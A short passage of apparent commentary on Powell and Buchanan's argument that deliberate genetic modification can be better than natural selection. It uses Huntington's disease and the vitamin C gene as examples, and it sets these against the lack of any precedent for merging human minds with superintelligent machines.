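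Selection is also weak against harm that comes late in life. The symptoms of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, after many carriers have passed on the gene. Selection acts only on how many descendants a person leaves, but parents care about how their child will live at 50, and they can prevent the disease by screening their embryos.

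Powell and Buchanan also argue that deliberate modification could be morally preferable to natural selection as well as more effective, because selection improves a population through early deaths and failures to reproduce, often with suffering on a massive scale. This is a good argument against treating evolved traits as sacred, but it doesn't justify every deliberate change, and they accept that people need rules of caution for deciding which ones to attempt. The vitamin C gene would be a relatively cautious start because most other mammals already have it and thrive, but there is no comparable precedent for joining a human mind to a superintelligent machine.
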